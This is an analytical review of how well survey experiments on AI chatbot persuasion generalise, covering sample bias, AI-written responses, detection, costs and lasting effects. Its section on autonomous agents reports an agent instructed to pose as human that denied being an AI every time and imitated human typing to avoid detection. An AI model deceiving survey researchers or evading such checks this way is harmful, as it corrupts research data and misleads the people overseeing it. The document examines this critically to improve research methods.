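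Political scientists have tested how well convenience samples match national ones by running the same experiments on both. *The Generalizability of Survey Experiments* (Mullinix, Leeper and colleagues, 2015) compared a national sample with four kinds of convenience sample and found many similar effects. It also compared the effects from 20 experiments run on both Mechanical Turk and a national sample, and found a correlation of 0.75. *Cross-Sample Comparisons and External Validity* (Krupnikov and Levine, 2014) found a correlation of only 0.41 between Mechanical Turk and a YouGov sample. The match was weaker where Krupnikov and Levine expected a treatment to affect groups differently.

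A high correlation means that treatments with larger effects in one sample tend to have larger effects in the other, not that the effects are equally large. If every effect on the panel were half the national one, the correlation would still be 1. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) rely on such comparisons when they argue that the relative importance of prompts, training and personalisation should generalise even if the absolute effects don't. That is a reasonable reading. The comparisons support their conclusion that extra training has a larger effect than personalisation, but give less support to any specific estimate of how many points a chatbot would move the British public.

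Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018) considered two explanations for why convenience samples and national samples give similar results. Treatments might affect most people about equally, or effects might vary a lot from person to person but in ways unrelated to joining a convenience sample. Either would make the covariance between joining the sample and the size of the treatment effect close to zero. They compared effects within subgroups across 27 pairs of original and repeated experiments, with 101,745 survey responses. With some exceptions, the effects varied little between subgroups, which favours the first explanation.

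Most of the original experiments used KnowledgePanel, whose owner recruits members by dialling random telephone numbers or writing to random addresses. The owner gives internet access to members who lack it, so the panel includes people whom Prolific cannot reach. Still, everyone on KnowledgePanel has agreed to answer surveys regularly. If results from the two kinds of panel match, that is strong evidence that the recruitment method makes little difference, but weaker evidence that the results hold for people who refuse to join any panel.

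*Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) tested variation across a wider range of places, repeating 28 published psychology findings with 15,305 people in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. Only 15 findings held up by the usual test of significance. Effect sizes varied detectably between samples for 11 of the 28, mostly those with large effects overall. Effects that were close to zero overall were rarely large in particular places, and results differed little between people who took part online and those in a laboratory. For these short tasks, results depended more on which finding was tested than on which sample was used.

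### Whether this holds for experiments with AI

Jost suggests asking whether the trait that makes a sample unusual also affects how the treatment works. Students are a poor choice for a study of how complicated messages affect understanding, but may be fine for one on whether the source of a message matters. Coppock and McClellan (2019) are generally reassuring about online samples and say few theories exclude the sort of people who take online surveys. They give a theory that depends on digital literacy as a possible exception, and many experiments with AI fit that description.

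In most replicated survey experiments, everyone in a group reads the same text. A chatbot's replies depend on what each person types, so every conversation is different, as Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) point out in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*. They also argue that people's ideas about the chatbot, such as whether it is an expert or is repeating a company script, affect how they respond. In published transcripts of a chatbot that argued against conspiracy theories, they found people who rejected its points because they thought it was gullible. Experiments on AI persuasion rarely measure these ideas. Wardle and colleagues give good reasons to expect people to respond differently, but they don't show that panel members differ from the public in this way.

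Familiarity probably matters less for persuasion than for uplift, because a persuasive chatbot will present its case to anyone who types a few words, while a novice in a laboratory has to ask for help and notice when the answer is wrong. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, some people with AI access hardly used it, while others exchanged as many as 1.4 million tokens (words or pieces of words) with the models. Four in ten never uploaded an image, although a photograph of their cells might have helped a model diagnose a problem.

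Even so, Hong and colleagues did not find that prior experience with language models changed the benefit of access to them. They could test this only for growing cells, because too few people completed the other main tasks. About 69% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group. With 153 participants, the trial could detect only a very large difference between experienced and inexperienced users. If each made up half of the sample, the benefit would have to be roughly 30 percentage points larger for one half than for the other to be statistically significant. Everyone had also received four hours of training in using language models, which would have narrowed the gap between experienced and inexperienced users. Heavier users were not detectably more successful either, so more familiarity may not help much with this task.

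There is more data on persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) compared the chatbots' advantage over human persuaders across 49 groups of participants, defined by 14 demographic, political and psychological traits. The advantage was statistically significant in 45 of the groups. It varied reliably with only two traits, people's prior opinion and their knowledge of the issue. It was 7.0 points for people at the 25th percentile of knowledge and 5.4 for those at the 75th. An unusually well-informed panel would therefore lower the estimate by a point or two but wouldn't reverse it. But these figures describe the gap between AI and human persuaders, which could stay the same even if some people were much easier for both to persuade.

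The earlier experiments suggest that people differ in how far their views move. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) measured an average effect of 9.4 points among all participants and 15.2 among those who initially disagreed. The difference arises partly because people who already agree have less room to move up the scale. A panel with too many opponents of a policy would therefore exaggerate the chatbot's average effect on the public. The same researchers found that personalising the argument added less than half a point, which they take as a sign that people don't respond very differently to different messages. That may be true of which argument works best, but the same argument could still move some people by 12 points and others by 4.

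Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study is a clear case where familiarity could change a result. They found that a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated made no meaningful difference to persuasion, while disclosing the chatbot's purpose and instructions roughly halved its persuasive effect. In every group, including the one without a label, 98% to 99% of people said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot, so, as the researchers note, almost nobody learned anything new from the label.

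The label's effect could be different in a less experienced population. The chatbot moved people in the unlabelled group by 12.6 points. Suppose the label makes the chatbot completely unpersuasive to anyone who would otherwise have mistaken it for a human, and has no effect on anyone else. If 2% would make that mistake, the label lowers the average by about 0.25 points, far too little for the experiment to detect. If 30% would, it lowers the average by 3.8 points. The experiment ruled out effects larger than 3.7 points among its own participants. This is an extreme assumption, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier work in which persuasion was similar whether people believed they were talking to an AI or a human. But the experiment doesn't show whether the label affects people who don't recognise a chatbot, because it included hardly any.

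### Which findings researchers have repeated elsewhere

Researchers have shown several times that chatbots can change the political opinions of British Prolific members. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr deliberately recruited from the same population as Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), used the earlier study's most effective prompt with a newer model, and found the effect again. Their estimate of 12.6 points can't confirm the size of the effect, though, because they chose 60 issues on which people had been relatively easy to persuade.

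The effect also extends beyond Britain. Akbulut and colleagues pooled their American, British and Indian participants and found that talking with the model changed policy beliefs more than reading a set of cards did. They also cite experiments in which chatbots persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. However, their participants came from crowd-working platforms, so the result does not cover people who avoid those platforms.

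Evidence that AI can beat human persuaders has a similar gap. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) recruited varied human persuaders, including four world debating champions and canvassers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations, but all the people being persuaded came from Prolific. Hölbling and colleagues had earlier found no average difference between AI and human persuaders, though results varied a lot between studies. Recruitment probably doesn't explain this variation, since most of the studies had used Prolific. In an exploratory analysis, the model, the topic and the form of the conversation together accounted for about four-fifths of the variation, although 12 estimates are very few for such an analysis.

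The two uplift trials in the table can't serve as replications of each other because they used different tasks as well as different participants. Zhang and colleagues found that AI made novices about four times as accurate on computer-based problems, whereas Hong and colleagues found no detectable improvement in completing the core laboratory work. We can't tell how much of this difference in results comes from recruitment. Giving the laboratory tasks to a different group of novices would answer that, but would take another eight weeks in a laboratory.

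A persuasion experiment would be much easier to repeat on a panel recruited at random. Jost says that even a modest random sample is often beyond a researcher's budget, and suggests that research groups share the cost. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, an experiment with 1,000 people split evenly between a chatbot and a control conversation would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, which is precise enough to tell whether a 12-point effect on Prolific falls to 6 in the wider population. The researchers should also ask how often people use AI and recruit extra people who never do. If the chatbot changed their opinions as much as it changed those of daily users, any excess of AI users on panels would matter much less.

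## Survey answers written by AI

Panel members differ from the public in many ways, and some now use a language model for part or all of the work of reading and answering survey questions. Neither quotas nor weights correct for this use of language models.

The damage depends on what the model contributes. A retired teacher might type her view of the flight tax into ChatGPT and paste back a tidier version, but the opinion is still hers. Another participant might paste in the question and submit whatever comes back, so that the study records the model's opinion. A third might tell an agent (here, software that operates a web browser by itself) to complete the study, so that no person reads it at all. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, call help with parts of a study "partial mediation" and handing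 over all of it "full delegation". Whether the model worded an answer or decided it matters at least as much to an experiment as how much of the study the model completed, but researchers can rarely tell which happened because the pasted text looks the same.

### Why estimates range from under 1% to 84%

Researchers have measured AI use in survey answers in different ways. Zulkey (2024), in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, describes a survey in which academics from three American universities asked Prolific members whether they used AI to answer open-ended questions. Rilla and colleagues counted everyone who copied or pasted anything on one page of a pilot study. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* compared the length of each answer with the number of keys pressed.

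Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and Mechanical Turk. They flagged people who copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, people who pasted text as many times as there were open questions, and people who admitted using AI.

Two other studies looked for AI agents. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) used test questions that separate agents from people. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used an automated check developed by Prolific, which also funded the study.

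| Study | Platform and date | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zulkey | Prolific, 2024 | People who said they had used AI for open-ended answers | Nearly a third of about 800 |
| Rilla and colleagues | Prolific, 2025 or earlier | Any copying or pasting on one page | 45% in a pilot |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* | Prolific, May to July 2025 | Pasted text, or too few keystrokes for the answer | About 9% of 928 |
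| Xu and Malkin | Prolific and Mechanical Turk, July and August 2025 | Repeated or lengthy pasting, or admitted AI use | 8% of 50 on Prolific, 84% of 49 on Mechanical Turk |
| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues | Seven platforms, published 2026 | Failing tests for agents | 6% to 41%, depending on the platform |
| Gordon and colleagues | Ten platforms, published 2026 | Failing Prolific's check for agents | 11% to 16% on Mechanical Turk, at most 1% elsewhere |

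The figure of nearly a third is the share of people who used AI. Most of them used it only sometimes, and the most common reason they gave was needing help to express their thoughts. AI could therefore have written far fewer than a third of the answers in any one survey.

The 45% figure is a poor measure of AI use. Rilla and colleagues at one point refer to "evidently LLM-mediated responses" in up to 45% of submissions, but their description of the pilot gives 45% as the share of people who copied or pasted at all. People also copy and paste for other reasons, such as looking up a word. In Xu and Malkin's data, 31% of participants copied or pasted at least once, but only 23% met the stricter tests. In Rilla and colleagues' main study, which blocked pasting and added checks for bots, 4.7% of participants tried to copy or paste.

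The choice of platform matters. Xu and Malkin's 8% rate on Prolific represents only four people, so the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 19%, but chance can't explain the gap between 8% and the 84% on Mechanical Turk. They found no sign of browser agents, which were not yet widely available, so the 84% apparently either pasted in AI-written answers or claimed to have used AI when they hadn't.

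The two estimates for agents are closer than they look. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues found a 6% failure rate on Prolific. But 2.4% of the people they tested in person failed too. If human participants online fail as often as those tested in person, and every agent fails, about 3.7% of the Prolific sample were agents. People answering carelessly at home may well fail more often than people under supervision, which would lower the figure further.

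Prolific has an interest in a low estimate of how many survey answers are written by AI. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that two of the study's authors work for the company and a third used to advise it. The study recruited only people with high approval ratings, which should also lower the estimate. In a trial run, Prolific's check flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and none of the 124 completed by people. Those systems were four commercial products and an agent built by Prolific, so the trial provides little evidence of how well the check works on software designed to avoid detection.

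Most of the bad data may still come from people. Gordon and colleagues found that differences between platforms in the quality of human answers were several times larger than the effect of agents or AI help. The responses they flagged on Mechanical Turk were also poor, whereas chatbots that they ran on the same survey beat people on nearly every measure, so the culprits were probably old-fashioned scripts. CloudResearch, another recruitment company, traced many apparent bots to people abroad with weak English. But Robinson, in *The Bots Have Arrived*, writes that the company has since detected fully autonomous agents attempting its surveys. (CloudResearch sells screening, so its interest may run the other way.)

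### The dispute over autonomous agents

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) argues that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a person. Westwood built an agent on o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and gave it a new age, income, education and party for each survey. The agent kept a record of its earlier answers so that later ones would be consistent with them. It made ten mistakes in 6,000 attempts at standard attention checks. It declined nearly all the tasks meant to expose superhuman ability, such as reciting the Constitution. Each survey cost about five cents to complete, while the typical payment to a respondent was $1.50.

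Westwood doesn't claim that AI agents dominate survey panels. The main objection in *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) is that completing a survey from a link is much easier than staying on a managed panel, where an agent would need an account with a believable history and would have to pass checks on its device and behaviour in study after study. One of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply in May 2026, and the authors posted it themselves.

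Their objection is good, and Westwood's procedure strengthens it. To save time, Westwood generated the answers without running the part of the program that imitates typing and mouse movements, so the 99.8% pass rate shows only that the agent could answer the questions, not that it could get past a platform's monitoring. But an agent doesn't need its own account, because a genuine member with a good record can log in and let it take over. NORC's *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026) cites a report that fraudsters already start surveys by hand before switching to bots.

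Rothschild and colleagues also complain that Westwood withheld the code. That is only partly right. Westwood released the code that generates and analyses the answers but withheld the scripts that enter them into a survey, which outsiders would need to test whether the agent escapes detection. Westwood has a similar complaint about Prolific's check, which outside researchers can't examine, so they can't verify its detection either.

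### What automated answers do to a treatment effect

Random assignment spreads automated answers evenly between the treatment and control groups, apart from chance. If they make up a share c of each group, the measured effect is

(1 − c) × human effect + c × automated effect,

where the automated effect is the difference between the groups among the automated answers alone. Take a human effect of 10 points and a c of 10%. If the automated answers don't respond to the treatment, the experiment gives 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 points. If they move by 40 points, it gives 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 40 = 13.

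In the first case, AI-written answers dilute effects just as careless answers do. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* found that 9% of answers were suspect, and its simulations suggest that this share could shrink effects by 10% and raise the required sample size by up to 30%.

AI answers can exaggerate an experiment's effect because a model can predict what the researchers expect. Westwood gave the agent a well-known experiment on whether Americans would support a military strike, in which some participants read that the target is a democracy and others that it is not. In an earlier run with people, 50% supported striking a non-democracy and 41% a democracy, a gap of 9 points. The agent's answers were 57% and 23% in favor, a gap of 34 points. If the agent produced 10% of the answers in a sample, the gap would be 11.5 points. In a second experiment,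 on attitudes to welfare, the exaggeration was only about 3 points.

The purpose of a persuasion experiment is even easier to guess, since participants rate the same policy before and after the chat. An AI agent that guesses the purpose may change its second rating to fit, but an agent that tries to stay consistent with its earlier answers may stick to its first rating. It isn't clear which tendency would be stronger, so researchers can't assume that automated answers make their estimates too low.

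Researchers can calculate how much automated answers could change a study's result. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the average effect was 9.4 points. If 8% of the answers were automated and moved by anything from 0 to 40 points, the average effect on human participants was between 6.7 and 10.2 points. That 8% couldn't account for the whole effect, because those answers would have had to move by about 118 points on a 100-point scale.

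This calculation assumes that the treatment doesn't change how many people use AI to answer. Suppose more people do so in the treatment group, because arguing with a chatbot is more tiring than going straight to the final questions. Real people average 50 in both groups, so there is no true effect, and automated answers average 70. If 15% of the treatment group and 5% of the control group are automated, the averages are 53 and 51, and the experiment would show a 2-point effect.

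### Why conversations are especially exposed

*Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a review of the evidence, rates tasks with a lot of writing as the most at risk, and a conversation with a chatbot is almost entirely writing. A participant can paste each of the chatbot's arguments into another AI system and paste back the reply, so that two models debate the flight tax instead of a person and a model. The pasted replies also change the treatment, because the chatbot's next argument depends on the reply it receives.

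Checks for effort may favour participants who use AI to write their answers. The answers that Xu and Malkin flagged had a median of 31 words, compared with 12 for the others, so a researcher reading the transcripts might think the flagged participants were the most engaged in the study. But only 67% of them passed a simple multiple-choice comprehension question, compared with 91% of the rest. Xu and Malkin suspect that some people used AI for the writing and then clicked through the other questions carelessly. In a persuasion study, a participant who did this would appear to have a thoughtful conversation but then give a meaningless rating.

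If a participant in an experiment on reliance consults a second AI system before deciding, the result partly measures how often the two systems agree.

Asking participants to write more may not always lead to more cheating. Xu and Malkin also ran a ten-minute version of their survey on Prolific with three extra open questions. They flagged 2% of participants in that version, compared with 8% in the other, though the difference could be due to chance. But arguing with a chatbot for several rounds takes more effort than filling in a few text boxes.

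### Detection, and who is left afterwards

Keystroke records are easy to collect and catch the most common behaviour, which is pasting. They miss people who retype an AI answer, and they can wrongly flag people who draft in another program. They also help detect some AI agents. When Xu and Malkin tested three commercial agents in February 2026, Perplexity's pasted its answers and Claude's entered text without registering any keystrokes, which is itself a sign of an agent. *FP-Agent* (2026) also found that typing, scrolling and mouse movements reliably distinguish browsing agents from people. The full version of Westwood's agent is designed to type letter by letter, with typos and corrections, so a platform would also have to detect simulated typing.

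Ordinary attention checks do little to detect a capable model. Asking participants directly whether they used AI can work, at least with commercial products. Gemini's agent refused every version of Xu and Malkin's survey, Claude's refused whenever the survey asked for human answers only, and Perplexity's reported using AI in 27 of the 28 surveys it completed. But Westwood's agent, which was instructed to pass as human, denied being an AI every time. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk backfired. With the block in place, 29% of the answers were useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question, and some participants seem to have disabled it.

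Supervising participants in person or by video is harder to get around, and in uplift trials it can also stop control participants from secretly using AI. But it brings back the problem of who takes part, because people willing to be supervised at a scheduled time are a narrower group than people willing to fill in a form whenever it suits them.

Screening changes the sample too. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, compared three screens on the same 11,114 respondents from a survey marketplace. Of these, 82% passed a set of trap questions, 52% passed an automated system, and 36% matched a voter file. Mercer concludes that removing bogus respondents generally improves the data but that no single method reliably solves the problem. A voter file will also miss real people who aren't registered to vote, and NORC warns that strict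 screening can exclude people with little digital skill or an unreliable connection.

Real participants whom a screen for automated answers removes by mistake may respond differently to a chatbot from those it keeps. Suppose a chatbot moves the least digitally skilled fifth of real participants by 16 points and the rest by 8.5, an average of 10. If 10% of the answers are automated and the chatbot doesn't affect them, the experiment's estimate is 9 points. A screen that removes every automated answer, but also half of the least skilled participants, raises the estimate only to 9.3.

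If only the treatment group has a conversation, keystroke records from it can flag AI use only in that group, and dropping the flagged participants undoes the balance that random assignment created. A researcher can avoid this by asking everyone an open-ended question before assignment and using the answers to screen for AI use. This screen won't catch people who start using AI only once the conversation begins, so the researcher should also report how much the result changes under different assumptions about them.

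## What persuasion experiments say about real audiences

A persuasion experiment on a survey panel measures only what a message does to people who are paid to attend to it, even if the panel is free of automated answers and its members respond to arguments exactly as the public does. Outside a survey, a campaign first has to reach people and get them to engage. It then has to change their minds, keep them changed until the decision comes, and get them to act.

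Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had participants rate their opinions before and after a chat, now the standard design, in more than 91,000 persuasive conversations. Participants first passed a short writing test and explained their initial opinion in writing. The average effect of 9.4 points is a shift in opinion within minutes, among people who had just spent about nine minutes on the subject.

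In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, some participants read a 200-word message written by AI instead of having a conversation with it. The message moved opinions by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and by 6.9 points when GPT-4.5 did. Conversations with the same models were 41% and 52% more persuasive, respectively. That is a clear advantage in a survey, where everyone receives the treatment. In a real campaign, the written message would have as large a total effect if about 50% more people read it than had the conversation.

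Differences in reach are usually much larger than that. Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, points out that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, whereas the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. (Tappin was also a lead author of the 2025 experiments.)

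### Getting people to talk to a chatbot

The political scientist John Zaller distinguished between receiving a message and accepting it. Experiments with forced exposure measure acceptance but not reception. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to measure both in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*.

The study began with two experiments on Prolific. In the first, 5,198 people each watched an unrelated video, watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing that illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents, or discussed that policy with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. The researchers chose the teacher's video because it had worked well in earlier research. The video and the chatbot each raised the share of people supporting the policy by about 13 percentage points. It made no detectable difference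 whether the chatbot introduced itself as an AI or as a human.

A three-minute video is longer than most political advertising, so the second experiment used real campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds. It had 5,267 participants, a newer model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and three issues, one of them argued from the conservative side. In the chatbot conversations, the typical participant typed about 90 words. The adverts and the chatbot again won over almost identical shares of people, though the adverts did slightly better on the full five-point scale, by 0.06 points.

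Participants couldn't skip the videos, and the researchers had told them to pay careful attention. Someone watching the same advert at home might be doing something else at the same time. The problem is different for the chatbot, because a conversation requires the other person to take part.

To find out how many people would talk to the chatbot, Chen and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to try it. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations in which the user wrote at least one message. When they then offered $1 for taking part, they spent $96.35 on advertisements and $168 on gift cards and got 102 conversations. The user wrote more than one message in 73 of these.

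Of the 8,253 people who saw the invitation offering a dollar, 73 (0.88%) wrote two messages to the chatbot. If each of those conversations had the lasting effect seen on Prolific, about 5 percentage points after five weeks, support among everyone who saw the invitation would rise by 0.0088 × 5 = 0.044 points, or roughly one person in 2,300. A political party might do worse, since a university ran these advertisements and people tend to respond more readily to universities.

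The conversations themselves may also have been less effective. Chen and colleagues assumed the conversations worked as well as those on Prolific, but a comparison of the transcripts suggested that Prolific members were more persuadable or more willing to engage. People who accept an invitation to discuss immigration with a chatbot probably care about immigration, and may have firmer views on it than people who take part for the fee.

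### The cost of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues combined these results to estimate the cost per persuaded voter. Their headline figures are $100 for adverts and $48 to $74 for chatbots. The finding that chatbots are cheaper depends on discounting the adverts' survey effect by 99% and not discounting the chatbots' effect.

For adverts, Chen and colleagues asked experts on survey experiments and campaigning how much of the effect measured in a survey would remain for a YouTube advert that viewers can't skip. Twelve of the 17 invited experts replied, with a median answer of 14% and a range from 1% to 60%. Chen and colleagues used the lowest answer, on the grounds that real campaigns often have minimal effects and that experts tend to overestimate persuasion. At 1%, a 5-point survey effect shrinks to 0.05 points, or one person in 2,000. Campaign professionals put the price at $50 per thousand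 views, so the 2,000 views needed to persuade one person would cost $100.

If a chatbot has a 5-point effect, one conversation in 20 persuades somebody. A conversation cost $2.39 on Prolific, $2.64 through the paid Meta campaign and $3.68 through the unpaid one, so persuading one person would cost about $48, $53 and $74 respectively.

If a share *a* of the survey effect survives in the real world for adverts, and a share *b* survives for chatbots, the costs are

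adverts: $1 / *a*
chatbots: $48 / *b* to $74 / *b*.

Adverts become cheaper than every kind of chatbot recruitment once *a* exceeds about 2%. At the experts' median of 14%, persuading a voter by advert costs about $7. To match that, the chatbot would have to work about seven times as well outside the survey as in it.

| Share of the survey effect that survives | Adverts at $50 per 1,000 views | Adverts at $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views | Chatbot conversations |
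|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $5 to $16 | $4,780 to $7,360 |
| 14% | $7 | $0.39 to $1.16 | $341 to $526 |
| 60% | $1.67 | $0.09 to $0.27 | $80 to $123 |
| 100% | $1 | $0.05 to $0.16 | $48 to $74 |

The lower price range for adverts comes from Google's data. At those prices, adverts are more cost-effective even if only 1% of their effect survives, but the higher price is based on what campaigns had recently paid in the 2024 American election.

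One reason to discount chatbots less than adverts is that a person who types a reply has at least read something, while an advert can play with nobody watching. But applying no discount is too generous, given what the transcripts showed and given that the $53 and $74 figures count a conversation as complete after one user message. Twelve guesses are also weak evidence for any particular discount, including 14%.

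Chen and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions and describe the calculation as a bounding exercise. They conclude that chatbots do not yet pose a much greater threat of mass persuasion than existing methods, and a less pessimistic figure for adverts strengthens that conclusion. The dollar figures are easier to misread. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026), a news report on the journal version, compares a range of $48–$75 with $100 without mentioning the discount.

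The term "persuaded voter" also overstates what the experiment measured, which was agreement with a statement about college tuition five weeks later, not voting. It refers to a person who agreed with the statement and would not otherwise have done so.

Adverts are also easier to scale. Chen and colleagues estimate that a month on YouTube could reach 42 million people, which gives 21,000 persuaded voters with the 1% factor and 294,000 with the 14% factor. Talking to all of Prolific's active members in the United States, about 110,000 people, would yield 5,500 persuaded voters. Showing the paid Meta invitation to half of all American adults would yield about 57,000, if people kept responding at the same rate.

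Newer models have since outperformed adverts in surveys. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* reports an experiment from August 2025 in which four models raised support for the tuition policy by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. On the minimum wage, the models' effect was 13.6 points. A technical fault had replaced the advert on that issue with a blank page, so the researchers used the earlier study's figure of 9.7 points, which fell to 5.9 when they reweighted it to match the new participants.

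If the lasting effect of a chatbot has also grown by half, its cost falls to between $32 and $49 per persuaded voter, still several times the $7 for adverts. Most of the expense is in finding people to talk to the chatbot, since running the model cost about 5 cents per conversation.

### Why paid attention may favour AI

In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders, a harder test than comparing it with adverts, which can't respond to the audience. The AI was 8.2 points more persuasive than ordinary Prolific members, 5.6 points more than winners of a persuasion tournament, 4.6 points more than elite debaters and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. The debaters had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research, and they could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned after two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could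 practise against the AI and see the responses it would have given in their place. The AI was still 4.1 points more persuasive.

The AI's advantage over coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write at human speed and length. Normally it sent 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under these limits, the number of checkable factual claims in the AI's conversations fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups of persuaders, human and AI, those who made more claims tended to be more persuasive.

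This makes the AI's advantage unusually sensitive to the setting. Six messages of 294 words come to almost 1,800 words, about the length of a long newspaper article. Paid participants have a reason to read them, but a voter who gets the same messages on a phone may read only the first two lines. Participants could leave after two exchanges, yet conversations with the normal AI lasted as long as those with the restricted one. The long messages therefore didn't drive participants away, but everyone in the study had set time aside for it.

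The format also held the humans back, because they argued by text with strangers and couldn't paste in prepared material. Some skills the canvassers learned on the job may not work in a chat window. The results show that AI beats experts at typed argument with paid strangers, but not that a campaign should replace its doorstep canvassers with AI. Hackenburg and colleagues limit their claim to text.

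### How much of the change lasts

Chen and colleagues surveyed the participants in their first experiment again after five weeks, and 3,412 of the 5,198 responded. The chatbot's effect on an index of three questions about immigrants and college costs had fallen from 0.36 to 0.21 points on a five-point scale, which is 57% of its original size. The video's effect had faded at almost the same rate. The increase in the share of people supporting the tuition policy had shrunk more, from about 13 percentage points to about 5, or 38% of its original size.

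Both figures come from the same participants. The second covers one question instead of three and counts only whether a person is on the supporting side. Someone who moves from "agree" to "neither agree nor disagree" drops one point on the scale but is no longer counted as a supporter. Hackenburg and colleagues found 36% to 42% after a month, on a 100-point scale, which is near the lower of these two estimates.

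In the longest follow-up, which Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) ran in September 2026, 2,782 people rated their opinions again five to ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead over humans had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5.

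The researchers argue that an effect still visible after months is hard to explain as carelessness or politeness towards the experimenters. This argument is convincing for the 1.9 points that remained but applies less to the 11 points that disappeared. Those could have been real changes of mind that faded, or agreeable answers that participants didn't feel bound by later.

The importance of a persuasion effect depends on how soon people will make their decision. A chatbot that shifts opinion on a flight tax by 8 points could decide a referendum held within the week but have almost no effect on one held ten months later. When an experiment reports only the immediate effect, its result applies to people who will decide almost at once.

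### From opinions to actions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* measured whether people signed real petitions, an outcome closer to what campaigns want. Across two experiments, 14,779 adults in the UK talked with a chatbot about either one of several petitions, on subjects from nuclear weapons to the treatment of pigs, or a neutral topic. To count as having signed, they had to enter their name and email address and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition. The persuasive conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

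The researchers found no sign that the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment (five models, each with three kinds of instructions) and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second.

Fifteen and eight versions are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. By the usual approximation, the first result is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.47 to 0.55, and the second with one from −0.60 to 0.79. If the true correlation were 0.5, an experiment with 15 versions would detect it only about half the time, and one with eight about a quarter of the time. Chance error in each version's estimated effect also pulls the correlation towards zero. In the second experiment, chance would account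 for roughly 30% of the variation in signing between strategies. These data rule out a close match between the two rankings, at least in the first experiment, but a moderate relationship is quite possible.

Telling the chatbot to supply facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions in the second experiment, but the worst of the eight strategies for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the model combine all the techniques. The researchers had seen a similar pattern in the first experiment and planned the second test in advance. How much people said they had learned correlated closely with opinion change in both experiments (0.87 and 0.85), but not detectably with signing.

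Even when the outcome is opinion, telling a model to supply facts doesn't always make it more persuasive. In the British experiments of 2025, this was the most effective instruction, beating a plain request to persuade by 2.3 points. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* tested the same instruction with newer models on American issues and found that it made no overall difference, and that it cut the effect of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, from 17.1 points to 12.7. The 2025 experiments remain good evidence about the models they tested, but their ranking of techniques is a less reliable guide to other models and other outcomes than it first seemed.

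Effects on opinions and signatures may differ because they occur in different people. In the petition experiments, opinions changed mainly among participants who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mainly among those who had. Someone who already wants fewer nuclear weapons doesn't need to be persuaded of that goal, but may never have signed a petition for it.

So the same unrepresentative sample can distort the two outcomes in opposite directions. A panel with too many opponents of a cause would exaggerate the chatbot's effect on opinions and understate its effect on signatures. Likewise, if most people who choose to talk to a campaign's chatbot are sympathisers, an opinion survey would show little or no effect even if the chatbot was gathering many signatures.

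All eight strategies raised signing by at least 16 points, so an experiment that finds a large effect on opinions is still a reasonable warning that AI could also get people to act. But it is a poor guide to which model or technique would be most effective at doing so.

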